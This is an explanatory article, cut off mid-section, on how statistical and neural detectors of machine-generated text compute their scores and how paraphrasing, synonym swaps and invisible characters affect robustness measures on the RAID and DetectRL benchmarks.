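# How paraphrasing and other text changes affect statistical and neural detectors of machine-generated text

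## How do statistical and neural detectors decide that a text is machine-written?

Machine-generated text detectors classify a text as written by a person or a language model, using only its wording. Teachers run them on essays, platforms run them on reviews and posts, and developers use them to keep machine output out of the training data for new models. Nearly all detectors compute a number from the text, compare it with a cutoff called the threshold, and flag the text if the number falls on the machine side.

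A statistical detector computes a score by applying a fixed formula, either to the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words (a likelihood-based detector) or to countable properties of the text, such as sentence lengths (a feature-based detector). It needs few labelled examples, and researchers call it zero-shot when it needs none. A neural detector is a neural network trained on labelled human and machine texts to tell the two apart. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) make much the same distinction and say that statistical detectors adapt easily to new language models.

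People usually change a text before it reaches a detector. They run drafts through grammar checkers and paraphrasing tools, swap words, and paste from software that leaves odd characters behind. Each change can shift the detector's score, by an amount that depends on what the score measures.

### Tokens, probabilities and predictability

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it outputs the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. *Glimpse* (2024), a paper on detection with proprietary models, gives an example in which the model assigns probabilities of 0.37 to "Joe", 0.24 to "Biden" and 0.11 to "Donald" after the word "President", with the rest spread over all other tokens. To generate text, a program picks one token, appends it, and repeats.

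Detection applies the same process to an existing text. At each position, the scoring model outputs probabilities for the next token, and the detector looks up the probability of the token that actually appears. The scoring model usually differs from the model that generated the text, because the person checking the text rarely knows which model that was, or cannot access its probabilities.

Multiplying hundreds of probabilities gives absurdly small numbers, so detectors add logarithms. The natural logarithm of 0.37 is about −0.99 and that of 0.11 is about −2.21. Averaged over a text $x$ of $L$ tokens, this gives the mean log-likelihood:

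$$\text{LL}(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_{<i}$ denotes all the tokens before position $i$. The value is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more predictable the text. Its negative is the log-perplexity, and $e$ raised to the log-perplexity is the perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from ten equally likely tokens.

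The same pass also gives each token's rank and the entropy at each position. A token's rank is its place when the vocabulary is sorted from most to least probable, so "Joe" has rank 1 and "Donald" has rank 3. The entropy, $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$ over all tokens $v$, measures how spread out the probabilities are, regardless of which token actually follows. It is low when one continuation is much more likely than the rest and high when many are plausible.

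### Why machine text tends to be predictable

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that people rarely use high-probability words for long stretches, and conjectured that this is because speakers avoid stating the obvious. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, produced text that got stuck in loops 74% of the time. Sampling at random from the full vocabulary produced incoherent text, because tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens add up to a sizeable chance of picking a bad one.

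Developers therefore sample from a trimmed or sharpened version of the probabilities. Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales. At a temperature of 0.5, "Joe" goes from about 3.4 times as likely as "Donald" to about 11 times. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 0.95. All three methods favour likely tokens, and a detector can pick up the shortage of unlikely ones. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), whose tool *GLTR* colours each word by its rank, found that human texts used words outside the top 100 predictions 2.41 times as often as generated texts did. Ippolito and Callison-Burch (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, argued that decoding methods had improved mainly at fooling people,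 while introducing statistical abnormalities that a program spots easily.

The predictability of the output depends heavily on the decoding setting. The table gives average perplexities for Holtzman and colleagues' GPT-2 texts and for texts that Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) generated with a small Llama model under 37 decoding settings in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*.

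| Text | GPT-2 Large (2019) | Llama-3.2-3B (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference text | 12.38 | 14.32 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | – |
| Temperature 0.7 | – | 4.10 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | – |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 11.07 |
| Nucleus, 0.95 | 13.13 | 19.07 |
| Temperature 1.0, no trimming | 22.73 | 38.08 |

Machine text tends to be more predictable than human text, but this reverses when the generator samples without excluding unlikely tokens. Dubois and colleagues found that after a change of decoding settings, some detectors went from ranking nearly every machine text above nearly every human one to ranking nearly every human text above nearly every machine one. The tendency has held up better for chat models than these figures might suggest. In *Fast-DetectGPT*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) detected ChatGPT's text more easily than the older GPT-3's, and suspected that instruction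 tuning and training on human feedback push a model further toward high-probability tokens.

### From log-likelihood to curvature

The simplest likelihood-based detector flags a text as machine-written when its mean log-probability per token is above a threshold. In a hypothetical example with a threshold of −2.5, a 100-token machine text has a mean of −2.0 and a human text of the same length has a mean of −3.0. Their perplexities are about 7.4 and 20.1, and their total log-probabilities are −200 and −300. The detector classifies both correctly, each by a margin of 0.5 per token, or 50 in total. An edit would have to lower the machine text's total by 50 to make it pass as human, while an edit that raised the human text's total by more than 50 would cause the detector to flag it falsely.

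Ranks offer an alternative to probabilities. The log-rank score is the average of $\log r(x_i\mid x_{<i})$, where $r$ is the rank, starting at 1. A text made up entirely of top predictions scores 0, and human texts score higher. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *DetectLLM*, divided one score by the other:

$$\text{LRR}(x)=-\frac{\sum_i \log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{\sum_i \log r(x_i\mid x_{<i})}$$

The ratio tends to be larger for machine text. On news articles from seven generators, the average AUROC was 0.81 for log-likelihood, 0.84 for log-rank and 0.86 for the ratio. AUROC is the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5. The gains are modest because all three scores share a weakness.

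Measures such as perplexity don't account for the fact that some subjects are hard to predict whoever writes about them. Hans and colleagues named this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is unsurprising given the prompt, but a detector sees only the answer, in which "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are an unlikely pair. The scoring model gave it a higher perplexity than the average for human text, which makes it look human-written. Conversely, a list of consecutive numbers is highly predictable even when a person typed it, so a detector can mistake it for machine text. A detector therefore needs a baseline for the particular text, and the better-known likelihood-based detectors differ mostly in how they get one.

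Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, took theirs from slightly altered copies. Their hypothesis was that machine text sits near a local peak of the model's log-probability, so that almost any small rewrite lowers it, while a rewrite of human text may raise or lower it. The score is the average drop:

$$d(x)=\log p(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log p(\tilde x)\big]$$

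To produce the altered copies $\tilde x$, the detector blanks out random two-word spans covering 15% of the words and has a second model, T5, fill the gaps. It makes about 100 copies, subtracts their average score from the original's, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the copies' scores. The measure is called "curvature" because a surface that falls in every direction from a point curves downward there. On fake news generated by the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot score. It needs about a hundred extra passes through the scoring model for each text.

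Fast-DetectGPT removes the copies. It leaves the text as it is and works out, at each position, what log-probability a token drawn from the model would have had on average. Because the preceding tokens stay fixed, a single pass supplies all the probabilities needed. Bao and colleagues define the score as the observed log-probability minus its expected value, divided by the standard deviation:

$$d(x)=\frac{\log p(x)-\tilde\mu}{\tilde\sigma}$$

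$$\tilde\mu=\sum_i\tilde\mu_i,\qquad \tilde\mu_i=\sum_v q(v\mid x_{<i})\log p(v\mid x_{<i})$$

$$\tilde\sigma^2=\sum_i\Big(\sum_v q(v\mid x_{<i})\log^2 p(v\mid x_{<i})-\tilde\mu_i^2\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the scoring model and $q$ is the model that supplies the alternative tokens. When they are the same model, the numerator is the text's total log-likelihood plus its total entropy, two older detection scores that each did worse when used alone. Machine texts scored around 3 and human texts around 0, and the method ran 340 times faster than DetectGPT.

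Suppose a passage has 100 positions, and at each one the model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and two others 0.25 each. The expected log-probability per position is about −1.04, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. A writer who picks the most likely token at 50 positions scores exactly 0, which is also the average score for text sampled directly from the model's own probabilities. A writer who picks it at 65 positions scores 3.0. A mild preference for the most likely word, invisible in any one sentence, therefore produces a strong signal over a page. The score measures how strongly a text favors likely tokens, whatever the cause.

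More elaborate detectors are not always more accurate. With the small GPT-Neo as the scoring model, plain log-likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.94 on ChatGPT's texts, compared with 0.82 for DetectGPT and 0.96 for Fast-DetectGPT. On GPT-4's texts, log-likelihood fell further behind Fast-DetectGPT (0.82 against 0.91) but still beat DetectGPT (0.62).

### Binoculars and the choice of threshold

Binoculars, the detector of Hans and colleagues, sets the text against a similar baseline but divides where Fast-DetectGPT subtracts. It uses two closely related models, by default Falcon-7B as $q$ and its instruction-tuned sibling as $p$. The numerator is the text's log-perplexity under $p$. The denominator is the cross-perplexity, the average surprise that $q$'s predictions would cause $p$ over the same text:

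$$B(x)=\frac{\log\text{PPL}_p(x)}{\log\text{X-PPL}_{q,p}(x)},\qquad \log\text{X-PPL}_{q,p}(x)=-\frac{1}{L}\sum_i\sum_v q(v\mid x_{<i})\log p(v\mid x_{<i})$$

The double sum is the same $\tilde\mu$ that appears in Fast-DetectGPT, so the two detectors are closely related. In the toy passage, if one model fills both roles, the writer with 50 most-likely tokens gets a ratio of 1.0 and the writer with 65 gets 0.90. Low values indicate machine text, whereas for log-likelihood and curvature high values do. The capybara paragraph scored 0.73, well below the published threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine-written. Its score stayed low because the baseline rose along with the perplexity. With ChatGPT as the generator, Binoculars detected over 90% of machine texts in several kinds of writing while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000.

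It gave the US Constitution a score of 0.76, well within the machine range, and placed three of eleven famous human texts on the machine side. These texts appear so often in training data that language models can reproduce them almost word for word. Strings of random tokens averaged 1.35, further into the human range than actual human writing, which averaged about 1. These errors show that a likelihood-based score measures how readily a model similar to the scoring model would produce a text, which usually, but not always, indicates whether a machine wrote it.

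None of these formulas comes with a threshold, so someone has to choose one, normally by deciding how many false accusations to tolerate. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) set each detector's threshold at the score that 99% of the documents in one half of their unedited human texts stayed below. On the other half, the thresholds flagged about 1% as intended, averaged over nine detectors. That rate holds only for texts that resemble the unedited human texts used to set the threshold. The threshold of −2.5 in the 100-token example is a midpoint chosen for convenience. A cautious school would set it nearer to zero, which would let more machine texts through and leave those still caught closer to the threshold.

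### Counting features instead of probabilities

Feature-based detectors are also called "statistical", but they don't use a language model to score the words. Some of the features are simple, such as readability and sentence-length spread. A readability formula such as Flesch Reading Ease combines the average number of words per sentence with the average number of syllables per word. Sentence-length spread is the standard deviation of the number of words per sentence. For example, a paragraph with sentences of 18, 20, 19 and 21 words and one with sentences of 6, 31, 12 and 29 words would both average 19.5 words per sentence, but their spreads would be about 1.1 and 10.7.

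Another group of features measures vocabulary. Zipf's law holds that a word's frequency $f$ falls with its frequency rank $r$ roughly along a straight line on logarithmic axes, $\log f_{(r)}=-\alpha\log r+C$. (This rank orders words by how often the text uses them, not by a language model's predictions.) The slope $\alpha$ describes how heavily a text relies on its most common words. Dubois and colleagues measured 1.20 for human texts, 1.29 for machine texts at a temperature of 0.7 and 1.40 at 0.5. Human and machine texts differed more in lexical diversity, measured as the average number of words before the share of distinct words drops below 0.72. This was about 95 for human texts and 39 for machine texts at a temperature of 0.7. At a temperature of 1.0, it rose to 121 for machine texts, above the human figure, so these features depend on decoding settings just as perplexity does.

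A simple classifier, typically logistic regression, usually decides from the counts whether a text is machine-written, so these detectors need some labelled examples. They seem to work better the more closely those examples match the test texts. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes a logistic regression on the frequencies of single words and word pairs that detected top-k output from the largest GPT-2 with 93% accuracy. A threshold on total probability reached 83% to 85%. Gehrmann and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they trained on some sources and tested on others. Word counts reached an area under the curve of only 0.63, compared with 0.71 for average probability and 0.87 for a classifier on the share of words in each rank band. Their test was small, with 50 articles from each of six sources, but word frequencies clearly depend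 a lot on subject matter, which changes from one source to the next.

The two statistical branches respond to different edits, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other. Replacing a common word with a rare synonym can cut that token's probability a hundredfold while leaving sentence lengths unchanged. Joining two short sentences with "and" changes the spread of sentence lengths and the readability score but affects only a few token probabilities. In their survey *Machine Generated Text*, Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2022) treat feature-based detection as a separate approach for similar reasons, and suggest that it may withstand attacks aimed at neural networks and give verdicts that are easier to explain.

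### What a neural detector learns

The standard neural detector starts from RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that learned by filling in hidden words, with the text on both sides of the gap in view. It does not write text. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, describe the recipe in its plainest form. The program splits the text into tokens, keeps at most 512 of them, and puts a special marker at the front. RoBERTa turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on all the other tokens, and the vector $h$ at the marker stands for the whole text. A linear layer multiplies it by a set of weights and adds a constant, $z=Wh+b$, which gives one number for "human" ($z_0$) and one for "machine" ($z_1$). A final step converts them into a probability:

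$$f(x)=\frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0}+e^{z_1}}$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the true labels, with $y=1$ for machine and $y=0$ for human:

$$\text{loss}=-\big[y\log f(x)+(1-y)\log(1-f(x))\big]$$

If the detector gives a machine-written text a 0.9 probability of being machine-written, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives the text a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the corrections. Training adjusts every weight in the network, 125 million of them in the smaller RoBERTa. The detector then compares $f(x)$ with the threshold, as it would any other score.

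A network trained this way isn't limited to predictability. It can use whatever separates the two sets of training texts, including information that is lost in an average over tokens. For example, a text whose first half averages −1.0 and whose second half averages −3.0 has the same mean log-likelihood as one that stays at −2.0 throughout, though the first may well be a splice of machine and human writing. *Beyond Global Scalars* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this loss of information its main criticism of single-number scores. It lists stock phrases such as "delve into" and rigid discourse structures among the cues that a trained network can pick up. Gehrmann and colleagues noticed another cue in GPT-2's writing, which kept repeating a character's surname where a person would have switched to "he". In OpenAI's tests, a fine-tuned RoBERTa recognised the largest GPT-2's output about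 95% of the time and beat a fine-tuned GPT-2 of equal size. *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020), an early survey, suggests that RoBERTa did better because it reads text in both directions.

The same freedom lets the network learn features specific to its training data. If the machine texts in training come mostly from one generator, or the human ones mostly from one website, the network may learn the quirks of that generator or the topics of that site. Mitchell and colleagues gave this as their reason for avoiding trained detectors. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* gives the clearest early demonstration. A RoBERTa detector trained on top-k samples from the largest GPT-2 was about 99% accurate on other top-k samples but about 50% accurate, no better than chance, on plain samples from the same model, because it had learned to recognise a decoding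 setting. A detector trained on nucleus samples stayed accurate on all three sampling methods, so the choice of training data mattered more than the network did. Shen and colleagues report a worse form of the problem in recent detectors, which can label human writing from an unfamiliar field as machine text with near-total confidence.

### Detectors between the two families

Statistical and neural detectors are better seen as two ends of a range than as separate categories. GLTR is slightly in from the statistical end because it fits a logistic regression to token ranks grouped into bands. *STADEE* (2023) goes further and feeds token statistics into a deep classifier. Li and colleagues' NeuroStat uses both the full sequence of token log-probabilities and the internal vectors from one language model, and trains the whole detector on labelled texts.

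Another group of detectors keeps the statistical formula but trains the model used to compute it. ImBD, from *Imitate Before Detect* (2024), tunes the scoring model toward the style of machine writing and then reduces the text to a single score, much as Fast-DetectGPT does. In tests on news articles using ChatGPT, both detectors were nearly perfect on fully generated text, but ImBD was better on text that ChatGPT had only revised. Averaged over rewriting, polishing, expanding and generating, ImBD reached an AUROC of 0.96 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.69.

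DetectAnyLLM, a similar detector from 2025, was trained on only 500 pairs of human texts and machine-polished versions. Shen and colleagues trained two sizes of an ordinary RoBERTa model on the same pairs. The smaller model equalled DetectAnyLLM's AUROC and trailed slightly on three other measures, and the larger one beat it on all four. At least on that benchmark, much of the advantage over untrained scores seems to come from the labelled examples, and less from using a probability formula.

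## How is robustness measured, and what can the measurement hide?

Researchers measure a detector's robustness by running it on a set of human and machine texts, editing some of the texts, and running it again. Any such edit counts as an attack, whether it is meant to evade detection or only to correct spelling. The result depends on which measure the researchers compare, how they set the threshold, and which texts they edit. Under the same attack, a detector can improve on one measure and get worse on another.

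### The main measures

Most measures come from two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine texts that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that it flags. A more lenient threshold raises both, so each detector has a curve of TPR against FPR. The area under that curve is AUROC, the chance that a machine text $M$ outscores a human text $H$:

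$$\text{AUROC}=\int_0^1 \text{TPR}(t)\,dt=P\big(S(M)>S(H)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the false-positive rate and $S$ is the detector's score. AUROC does not require choosing a threshold. TPR at 1% FPR uses a single point on the curve. The researcher sets the threshold so that 1% of clean human texts score above it, then calculates the fraction of machine texts that score above it.

Post-attack accuracy is the share of texts that the detector classifies correctly after the edit, but usage varies. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), one of the two benchmarks that most later work relies on, reports "accuracy" on machine texts alone at a 5% false positive rate, which is the true positive rate.

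Attack success rate usually means the share of previously caught machine texts that the detector misses after they are edited. Suppose a detector catches 74 of 100 machine texts before editing and 68 after. If the only change is that it now misses six texts it had caught, the success rate is 6/74, or 8%. If it misses 16 texts it had caught but catches ten it had missed, the success rate is 16/74, or 22%, although the total caught is still 68.

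### A small drop can leave a weak detector

Papers often report robustness as the drop in a detector's score after the text is changed. This can hide how well the detector works, since one that guessed at random would show no drop. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) reports results for random word replacement, averaged over rates from 5% to 50%. The AUROC of an entropy-based detector fell from 0.65 to 0.60, while that of Binoculars fell from 0.98 to 0.79. Binoculars lost nearly four times as much, but it was still far better after the attack than the entropy detector was before it.

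A detector whose AUROC falls less after a text change can still catch fewer machine-generated texts at a strict threshold. When Shill and Nandi replaced words with synonyms, the AUROC of RADAR, a neural detector trained against a paraphrasing model, fell by 0.008, and that of Binoculars fell by 0.181. At a 1% false-positive rate, Binoculars still caught 30% of the machine-generated texts after the replacement, while RADAR caught 16%, compared with only 24% before it.

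### How AUROC can rise while detection falls

Shill and Nandi also ran Binoculars on machine texts that a paraphrasing model had rewritten. The detector's AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935, but its TPR at 1% FPR fell from 0.74 to 0.68, a drop that AUROC alone would hide.

Both can be true because AUROC also gives credit for machine texts that the detector misses. A machine text above the threshold outscores at least 99% of human texts, so its chance of winning a random comparison is close to 1. If a missed text wins with an average chance of $w$, then:

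$$\text{AUROC}\approx \text{TPR}+(1-\text{TPR})\times w$$

Solving for $w$ in each condition gives:

| | Clean | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Machine texts caught at 1% FPR | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Machine texts missed | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Chance that a missed text outscores a human text ($w$) | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Approximate AUROC | 0.854 | 0.936 |

Paraphrasing brought the machine texts' detector scores closer together. The lowest scores rose above those of most human texts, and some of the highest fell below the detection threshold. AUROC rose overall because the first change affected it more than the second. But a school that flags only texts scoring above 99% of human writing would still miss a machine text that scores above 80% of it.

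AUROC and the true positive rate (TPR) at a fixed false positive rate (FPR) can move in opposite directions even when the text hasn't been altered. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, tested an add-on that rescales Fast-DetectGPT's scores. On unedited texts from one benchmark, the add-on raised AUROC from 0.471 to 0.478 but lowered TPR at 5% FPR from 0.27 to 0.20. On another, it lowered AUROC by 0.010 but raised TPR from 0.16 to 0.18.

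Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025), in *Beyond Easy Wins*, object that AUROC weights every false-positive rate equally, including rates too high to tolerate in practice. Their weighted version multiplies the TPR at each false-positive rate $t$ by a factor proportional to $e^{-kt}$, with $k=20\ln 2$, so the weight halves with every five percentage points. About half of the total weight then falls below 5% FPR, compared with a twentieth in the standard AUROC. Other papers cut the curve off at a low FPR. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* also reports the partial area up to 5% FPR, and *Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses the area up to 1% because the full AUROC had saturated and hid differences between detectors.

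Some detectors cannot reach low false-positive rates. Dugan and colleagues found that the commercial detector ZeroGPT never got below 16.9%. Estimates at these rates are also noisy, since a 1% threshold fitted to 720 human texts depends on about the seven highest scores. Shill and Nandi give a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 12.9 points for the six-point fall in Binoculars' detection rate.

### Refitted and fixed thresholds

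Anyone who uses a detector has to choose a threshold before the text arrives. Many evaluations instead fit a new threshold to each test set, often the one that maximises Youden's J, which is TPR minus FPR. *DetectRL* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), the other widely used benchmark, does this. Refitting gives each detector its best possible result on that set, but it cannot show how many more human texts a threshold chosen earlier would flag.

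Tang and colleagues tested the same detectors with refitted thresholds and with thresholds carried over from a different benchmark. On unedited English texts from DetectRL-X, a later benchmark, Binoculars caught 9% of the machine texts with a threshold refitted to a 5% false positive rate. With the carried-over threshold, it caught 57% but also flagged 30% of the human texts. A paper that reported only the share of machine texts caught could make the detector look useless or fairly good, depending on the threshold.

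RAID sets a separate threshold for each kind of writing to hold the false-positive rate at 5%. A RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2's output needed a threshold of 0.032 for news and 0.998 for poetry. With the news threshold, it would flag more than 5% of human poems, but the per-domain results do not show this. Default thresholds can also produce many false positives. At a cutoff of 0.5, another RoBERTa detector, trained on ChatGPT's answers, flagged 15.8% of RAID's human texts.

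*Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) describes a RoBERTa detector that separated human from machine-generated text well on unfamiliar data but had a badly placed default threshold. The paper treats tuning the threshold on the test domain as an "oracle ceiling", and fixing it on validation data from the training distribution as the realistic option. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) fixed the threshold on such validation data for two benchmarks, where their detector averaged 93% balanced accuracy (the mean of TPR and one minus FPR). On RAID, they reached 99% TPR at 5% FPR under an easier assumption, because they followed the official rule and fitted a threshold for each domain.

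Ayoobi and colleagues try to measure stability. For each scenario, they find the threshold with the highest J and record the false-positive rate there. They then multiply the average weighted AUROC by a factor that shrinks as those rates vary more, falling by half when their standard deviation reaches ten percentage points. Because the threshold changes with each scenario, the measure is only an indirect guide to the false-positive rates that a user with one fixed threshold would face.

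### F1 and the mix of texts

Many papers report the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really are machine-written, with recall, another name for TPR:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Precision, and therefore F1, depends on the share of machine texts in the test set. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to that share. Its F1 is 0.67 when the classes are equal in size, 0.86 with three machine texts per human text, as in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, and 0.18 when only a tenth of the texts are machine-written. TPR, FPR and AUROC don't depend on that share.

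In Wu and colleagues' results, for example, an entropy detector had an F1 of 0.67 on machine texts produced with one kind of elaborate prompt and 0 on those produced with another. Its AUROC was worse than guessing on both sets, at 0.29 and 0.23. The fitted threshold flagged every text in the first set and none in the second. When a detector ranks most human texts above most machine texts, flagging everything and flagging nothing can tie for the best available J, at zero. The difference in F1 then reflects which of the two the fitting procedure happened to pick.

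### How RAID and DetectRL are built

RAID starts from 14,971 human documents of eight kinds: news, Wikipedia introductions, paper abstracts, recipes, Reddit posts, poems, book summaries and film reviews. For each document, Dugan and colleagues gave 11 generators, including GPT-2, GPT-4 and Llama 2, a prompt containing its title. They used greedy decoding and plain sampling, and repeated both with a penalty on reusing words where the generator allowed it. This produced 509,014 machine texts. They then applied eleven attacks, from British spelling to paraphrasing, to every human and machine text, for a total of 6,287,820 texts including the originals.

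The attacks in RAID assume an attacker who knows nothing about the detector and has one try. RAID tests detectors as their makers supplied them, without training any on its own data. It withholds the labels for 10% of that data as a hidden test set for a public leaderboard, which lists detectors trained on RAID separately.

DetectRL is smaller and covers more kinds of rewriting. It has 2,800 human texts from each of four sources (arXiv abstracts, BBC news, amateur fiction and Yelp reviews), all written before ChatGPT's release, and machine texts from GPT-3.5-turbo, PaLM-2, Claude-instant and Llama-2-70b. Some machine texts come from plain prompts and others from prompts designed to produce a human style. Wu and colleagues paraphrased texts, translated them into Chinese and back, had language models polish them, and altered characters and words. They also mixed texts, for instance by replacing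 a quarter of a machine text's sentences with human ones while keeping the machine label.

The neural detectors in DetectRL's main comparison were trained on the benchmark's own training data. Their average AUROC of 0.97 or higher on every type of attack therefore measures performance on a familiar kind of text. RAID's results for off-the-shelf detectors don't measure the same thing, so a comparison of statistical and neural detectors can depend on the benchmark.

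Shill and Nandi found a labelling fault in some of DetectRL's prepared data files. In one evaluation set, 336 of the 1,008 records labelled as human contain machine text, so a perfect detector would appear to have a false-positive rate of 33%. In the matching training set, 10,847 of the 32,574 records labelled as human have the same fault. They confirmed the fault by matching the records to DetectRL's source files, which don't have it, and drew their own sample from those files. They also noticed that some machine documents, mostly from one generator, are easy to detect because they open with a chatty introduction that no human text has.

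### Checking that the meaning survives

An attack that ruins a text can count as a success. Binoculars rated strings of random tokens as very human, so scrambling a machine text would defeat it but leave nothing worth submitting. Benchmarks therefore need to check how much the edit damaged the text.

Dugan and colleagues reviewed edited texts by hand and limited most attacks to a share of the possible changes, so that readers would not notice the edits. Their synonyms had to match the original word's part of speech and have a similar embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning. Wu and colleagues checked their back-translated texts with BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. They acknowledge that their mixed texts often lack coherence. Mady and colleagues generated paraphrases for training and kept only those whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least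 0.85 with the original's, where 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. They chose this cutoff because lower ones let through paraphrases that changed the meaning.

Shill and Nandi measured the cosine similarity between the original and edited versions of the RAID texts. It averaged 0.92 for synonym substitution, which changed about a fifth of the words, and 0.87 for paraphrasing, which changed nearly all of them. It was 0.997 for shuffling the digits in numbers, even though this can make the dates and prices in a news story wrong. High similarity shows that a text is still about the same thing, but not that it is still accurate. An average can also hide failures, such as one paraphrased document that consisted only of an ellipsis.

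### Attacking the human texts as well

Most robustness tests edit the machine texts and compare them with unedited human ones. With this design, an attack can appear to improve a detector. In RAID, inserting invisible characters into the machine texts raised one RoBERTa detector's accuracy from 59% to 99.9% and lowered another's from 45% to zero. Dugan and colleagues noted that the attack seemed to make detectors give every text the same label, and left the matter for future work.

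DetectRL also tests edited human texts against unedited machine texts. Log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.89 when neither set was edited. Misspellings and word swaps lowered it to 0.36 when Wu and colleagues applied them to the machine texts and raised it to 0.995 when they applied them to the human texts. They suggested that human writing contains more of the irregularities that such edits bring out. A simpler explanation is that the edits make any text less predictable, which moves machine texts toward the human range and human texts further from the machine range.

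Shill and Nandi applied each attack to both classes. With $H_a$ and $M_a$ for the human and machine texts after attack $a$, the two designs differ in one term:

$$\text{one-sided}=\text{AUROC}\big(S(H),S(M_a)\big)$$

$$\text{two-sided}=\text{AUROC}\big(S(H_a),S(M_a)\big)$$

They sampled 1,440 human and 720 machine documents from each benchmark and ran nine detectors: seven likelihood-based ones (including three versions of Fast-DetectGPT with different scoring models), RADAR and a RoBERTa classifier. Eleven attacks on RAID and seven on DetectRL gave 162 detector-attack pairs. Each detector used the threshold set on clean text throughout. For Binoculars on RAID, that threshold was a ratio of 0.869, stricter than the published 0.901. Binoculars flagged 6 of the 720 held-out clean human texts and 531 of the 720 clean machine texts. With invisible characters inserted, it flagged 886 of the 1,440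 human texts.

In the one-sided comparison, AUROC rose in 39 of the 162 pairs, and 31 of those gains were statistically significant. In the two-sided comparison, no pair showed a significant gain, and 29 of the 31 earlier gains became significant losses relative to clean text. Binoculars' gain under paraphrasing was among them, with a two-sided AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.854 on clean text.

The clearest case is log-likelihood with invisible characters. Its AUROC on RAID was 0.752 on clean text, 0.996 when only the machine texts were edited (one-sided), and 0.576 when the human texts were edited too (two-sided). At the threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, it flagged 98% of the edited human texts. Shill and Nandi express such shifts in units of the gap between the average human and machine scores on clean text. On a scale where the clean human average is 0 and the clean machine average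 is 1, the attack raised the human average by 2.3, to 2.3, and the machine average by 1.4, to 2.4. Both ended far above the old threshold and almost level with each other. The one-sided AUROC was nearly perfect because that test compared edited machine texts, averaging 2.4, with unedited human texts, averaging 0.

Two-sided AUROC can mislead in the other direction. When a word-level attack from DetectRL altered both human and machine texts, log-likelihood kept a two-sided AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.91 on clean text. Yet its fixed threshold, which had caught 42% of the machine texts, caught almost none, because the scores of both classes had moved toward the human side while keeping their order. The protocol therefore also reports the shares of edited machine texts caught and edited human texts flagged at the fixed threshold.

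The design assumes that human writers' texts undergo the same edits as disguised machine texts. That is reasonable for grammar correction or polishing, but much less plausible for RAID's invisible characters, which surround every visible one. Text pasted from a web page might contain a few. The 98% figure shows what the score responds to, but it doesn't estimate how often a detector would wrongly flag an ordinary writer's text.

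The study covers only English, and its two corpora date from 2024 and contain text from models that are now several generations old. Shill and Nandi expect newer models to change the absolute numbers. They tested edits made after a text was written, but not prompts or fine-tuning meant to make a model's output harder to detect.

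## Why are statistical detectors often judged more robust than neural ones?

The view that statistical detectors withstand editing better than neural ones comes in large part from a single experiment. In *Adversarial Robustness of Neural-Statistical Features in Detection of Generative Transformers*, Crothers, Japkowicz and colleagues (2022) attacked two detectors by replacing words in the text. The accuracy of the RoBERTa-based detector fell from 0.780 to 0.030, while that of the detector based on readability and word-frequency measures fell only from 0.705 to 0.595. Later papers extended the conclusion to likelihood-based detectors, which work quite differently from the statistical detector in that experiment, and several others found neural detectors more robust.

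### The 2022 experiment

Crothers and colleagues built three detectors that differed only in their input. The statistical one used ten numbers per text. Two were readability formulas, the Flesch index and the Gunning-Fog index, which combines sentence length with the share of long words. Three were the slope of the Zipf line and two measures of how well the line fits. Three counted clichés, idioms and Shakespearean archaisms. The rest measured consistency, using phrasal verbs and references back to people or things already mentioned. Most of these features came from a 2017 method that detected machine-translated books with 98% accuracy.

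The neural detector used RoBERTa's embedding of the text, a list of 1,024 numbers. The combined detector joined the two lists into one of 1,034.

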